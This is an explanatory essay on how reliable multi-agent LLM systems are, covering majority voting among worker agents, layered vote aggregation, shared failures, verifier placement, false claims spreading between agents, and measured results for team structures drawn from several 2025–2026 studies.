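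Suppose the branches have two, two and zero yes votes. Four of the nine workers voted yes, so the overall majority is no. If each lead reports only the branch's majority, the top agent receives two yes votes and one no, and decides yes. This kind of reversal occurs in 54 of the 512 possible patterns of votes. If each lead instead reports the number of yes votes, the top agent can add the counts and always get the same result as a direct vote of all nine.

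The error rate rises when each branch reports only its majority answer. With nine workers in three branches of three, each wrong 20% of the time, a direct vote is wrong 2.0% of the time and a vote of branch majorities 3.0%. At a worker error rate of 30%, the formulas give 9.9% and 12.0%. Von Neumann's formula for two layers of perfect majority gates also gives 12.0%. The gap widens as layers are added. At the same 30% rate, with 27 workers and three layers, a direct vote is wrong 1.4% of the time and the layered vote 4.0%.

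A count takes two bits per branch instead of the one needed for a verdict, and the top agent still receives three messages instead of nine. A lead therefore has no good reason to pass on only the verdict of a yes-or-no vote, but a lead that summarizes in prose may drop the count without anyone noticing. For questions with many possible answers, the lead would have to pass on the count for every answer, because an answer that comes second in all three branches can still win overall.

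### When every worker starts from the same mistake

The nine-worker model also has a state of shared failure, which might arise when all the workers rely on the same wrong document. Let q be the chance of this state, p the chance that a worker is wrong in ordinary conditions, and r the chance that a worker is wrong during a shared failure. If H(x) is the chance that most workers are wrong when each errs with probability x, the error of the vote is

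(1 − q) × H(p) + q × H(r).

With q = 0.1, p = 0.2 and r = 0.8, a single worker is wrong 26% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 11.6% of the time. As workers are added, H(p) goes to zero, but H(r) goes to one because most workers are wrong during a failure. The error therefore falls toward q, which is 10%, so adding workers beyond nine can reduce it by less than two percentage points.

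The vote's margin is a poor guide to whether the result is wrong. In this example, even a 9–0 vote is wrong 10% of the time. If workers are wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, that figure rises to 24%.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni then added a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time and asked which votes it should check. With r = 0.8, checking the closest votes, about a quarter of all cases, cut the error from 11.6% to 7.9%, while checking the same number at random cut it to 9.1%. With r = 0.9, checking the closest votes left an error of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checks, because a severe shared failure usually produces a lopsided vote. The best rule for r = 0.9 checks unanimous votes first and leaves an error of 6.7%. If the verifier is always wrong during shared failures, checking every case leaves an error of 11.8%, slightly worse than not checking.

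A misread goal could have the same effect as a wrong document. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel all subscriptions that nobody has used for a year, and the lead agent tells the workers to cancel all subscriptions more than a year old. Nine workers who follow that instruction correctly could vote unanimously to cancel an old subscription that the user relies on every day. This is an inference from the model, since neither Krishnamaneni and Kurni nor the web-agent study tested it.

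Instructions between agents go wrong fairly often. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (Rong He, 2026) estimates from 1,012 annotated runs of multi-agent systems that about one brief in sixteen goes off-target. The estimate depends mostly on one system, and it is probably too high because failing runs tend to produce more briefs. If every worker misread such a brief the same way, voting among them could not bring the error below about 6%. Giving each worker the user's own words, or having several agents write the brief separately, should make the misreadings less alike.

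### Mistakes that spread between workers

Workers can also come to share a mistake by reading one another's messages, as in debate. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and varied how many other agents each copy could message. The number of that copy's direct contacts that adopted the claim averaged 0.67 when each agent had two contacts, 1.33 when it had four, and 1.67 when it had five. One contact in three adopted the claim in every arrangement, so extra links spread it only by exposing more agents.

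The experiment's design produced that steady third. Niu and colleagues told each agent how reliable its own source and its peer's report were, and the agents always followed the more reliable one. The peer's report had a stated reliability of 80%, higher than that of two of the six private sources. The experiment therefore shows how links spread an error, but not how easily agents believe one another in practice.

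Their theory compares the benefit of links with this risk. Suppose each agent takes a majority over its own answer and those of its contacts, and each answer is independently right 65% of the time. An agent then needs 16 contacts to be right 90% of the time. But a false claim keeps spreading if the product of the number of contacts, the exposure per link and the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim is more than one. With 16 contacts and an exposure of 0.12, the product is 0.64 if one exposed agent in three adopts the claim, and 1.28 if two in three do. In the second case, no number of contacts gives 90% accuracy while preventing the false claim from spreading.

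A plain vote avoids this conflict, because adding voters gives an error no new path between them.

### Copies of a job and shares of a job

Most agent teams do not vote. A lead agent splits a task and gives each part to a different subagent, for example company filings to one and news reports to another. This division provides no redundancy, because if the subagent that reads the filings makes a mistake, the others have no answer of their own to compare with it.

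Rong He compares the reports that reach a lead agent with the inputs to a majority gate in von Neumann's circuits. The gate's inputs are copies of the same signal, so adding inputs corrects more errors. But the reports concern different subtasks, and the final answer needs all of them, so adding reports corrects nothing and gives more chances for one to be wrong.

Suppose a task has four parts, each part goes wrong 5% of the time, and any error spoils the result. The task fails 18.5% of the time. If three agents did each part and voted, and their errors were independent, each part would go wrong 0.7% of the time and the whole task 2.9%. This takes twelve agents instead of four, and their votes must be comparable. MAKER applies the same idea to a much longer task, with a lead-by-k vote on each small step.

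*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) compares n independent agents that divide a task with one agent that fails as often as each of them. It proves that the team fails up to n times as often, and that adding a central agent that catches errors lowers the team's failure rate. In the example with four parts, a central agent that caught three errors in four would bring the failure rate from 18.5% back to 4.9%. But one agent that did all four parts would also have four chances to make a mistake, so the comparison is unfavorable to teams, and dividing the work need not cause extra errors.

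Each layer of reporting also loses information. Rong He examined 600 runs of a research agent and found that when a search returned a single result, the agent's next message mentioned it 57% of the time. He also accounts for subagents misreading their briefs, and calculates that a system with one layer of subagents keeps about 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep, while a system with two layers keeps 29%. These figures are uncertain, because an agent may rightly ignore a useless result, and may treat a subagent's report differently from a search result.

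In return, the top agent reads less, so there are fewer chances for a wrong item to enter the one context that lasts for the whole task. If 100 findings are each wrong 2% of the time, an agent that reads them all has a 13% chance of reading only correct ones. If it reads ten summaries with the same error rate, the chance is 82%. This generously assumes that a summary of ten findings is as reliable as one finding, and one wrong item does not always ruin an answer, as he acknowledges.

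Voting seems to be rare in everyday use. Only 7.8% of 7,244 recorded sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex ever started a subagent. When a session did start subagents, it started them one at a time in about three out of four cases, which is too few for a vote.

### Error amplification in measured teams

The largest comparison of team structures comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research, software repair and planning in the game Minecraft. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same total budget of reasoning tokens. In the table, the second column of figures follows from the success rates:

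| Structure | Tasks completed | Failures, relative to one agent | Reported error amplification | Extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | none |
| Separate agents, outputs joined | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 58% |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 263% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 285% |
| Coordinator plus peer messages | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 515% |

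Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text of the runs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They estimated that separate agents failed on only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. A 17-fold increase would be impossible, because one agent already failed on 53% of tasks. In their statistical model, error amplification did not significantly predict success once they controlled for the other measures of coordination.

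*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites the 17.2 and 4.4 figures alongside its theorem, but they do not measure the quantity the theorem bounds. The theorem limits amplification to the number of agents, and the main comparison used teams of at most four, so both figures exceed that limit.

These results also do not test voting. The separate agents' outputs were joined without a vote or comparison, so nothing could remove an error. The debating teams, which had to reach a consensus, come closest to a vote. They completed one point more than a single agent but took more than three times as many turns.

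Results differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On financial analysis, teams under a coordinator completed 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because agents could study filings, news and operations in parallel. On the Minecraft tasks, where crafting an item takes a few steps in a fixed order, single agents completed 56.8%, coordinated teams 28.2% and agents working separately 17.0%. In one example, a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both at once.

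Kim and Liu (2026) concluded that coordination greatly improves performance on tasks that can run in parallel. Their Google Research post, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, covered an earlier version of the study with 180 configurations. In the later version, with 260 configurations, the average change across all teams and tasks is −0.3%. Only financial analysis showed large gains, and on each of the other five task sets the best team improved on a single agent by less than 10% in relative terms.

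### Testing votes on actions and reports

Testing whether vote splitting explains the fall on Online-Mind2Web would require grouping actions by what they do. On websites they host themselves, experimenters could save the browser's state at each step, carry out every candidate action in its own copy, and count actions that lead to the same state as votes for the same action. They could then compare this method with counting votes by wording at 1, 5 and 20 candidates. If the two methods give different results on one task in five, detecting a five-point difference would take about 630 tasks.

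If success rises with more candidates when the system groups actions by their effects, the main problem was votes splitting among equivalent actions, and better grouping can solve it. If success still falls, the agent's most common action is wrong at important steps, and extra candidates help only when an arbiter or a checker evaluates them.

For teams, Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend keeping the tasks, tools and models fixed and including a single agent with the same budget. The missing comparison is between a team that divides the work and one in which three agents do each part and vote. The experimenters could also deliberately misstate the goal in one run out of ten. In some of those runs, all workers would receive only the same faulty brief, and in others they would also receive the user's original request. Niu and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and the spread of false messages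 in the same workflow.

If three agents on each part of a task outperform a single agent with the same budget, redundancy works for reports as it does for short answers. If the workers vote for a goal misstated in their brief even when they have the user's original request, an agent or a person has to catch the error before the work starts by comparing the brief with that request.
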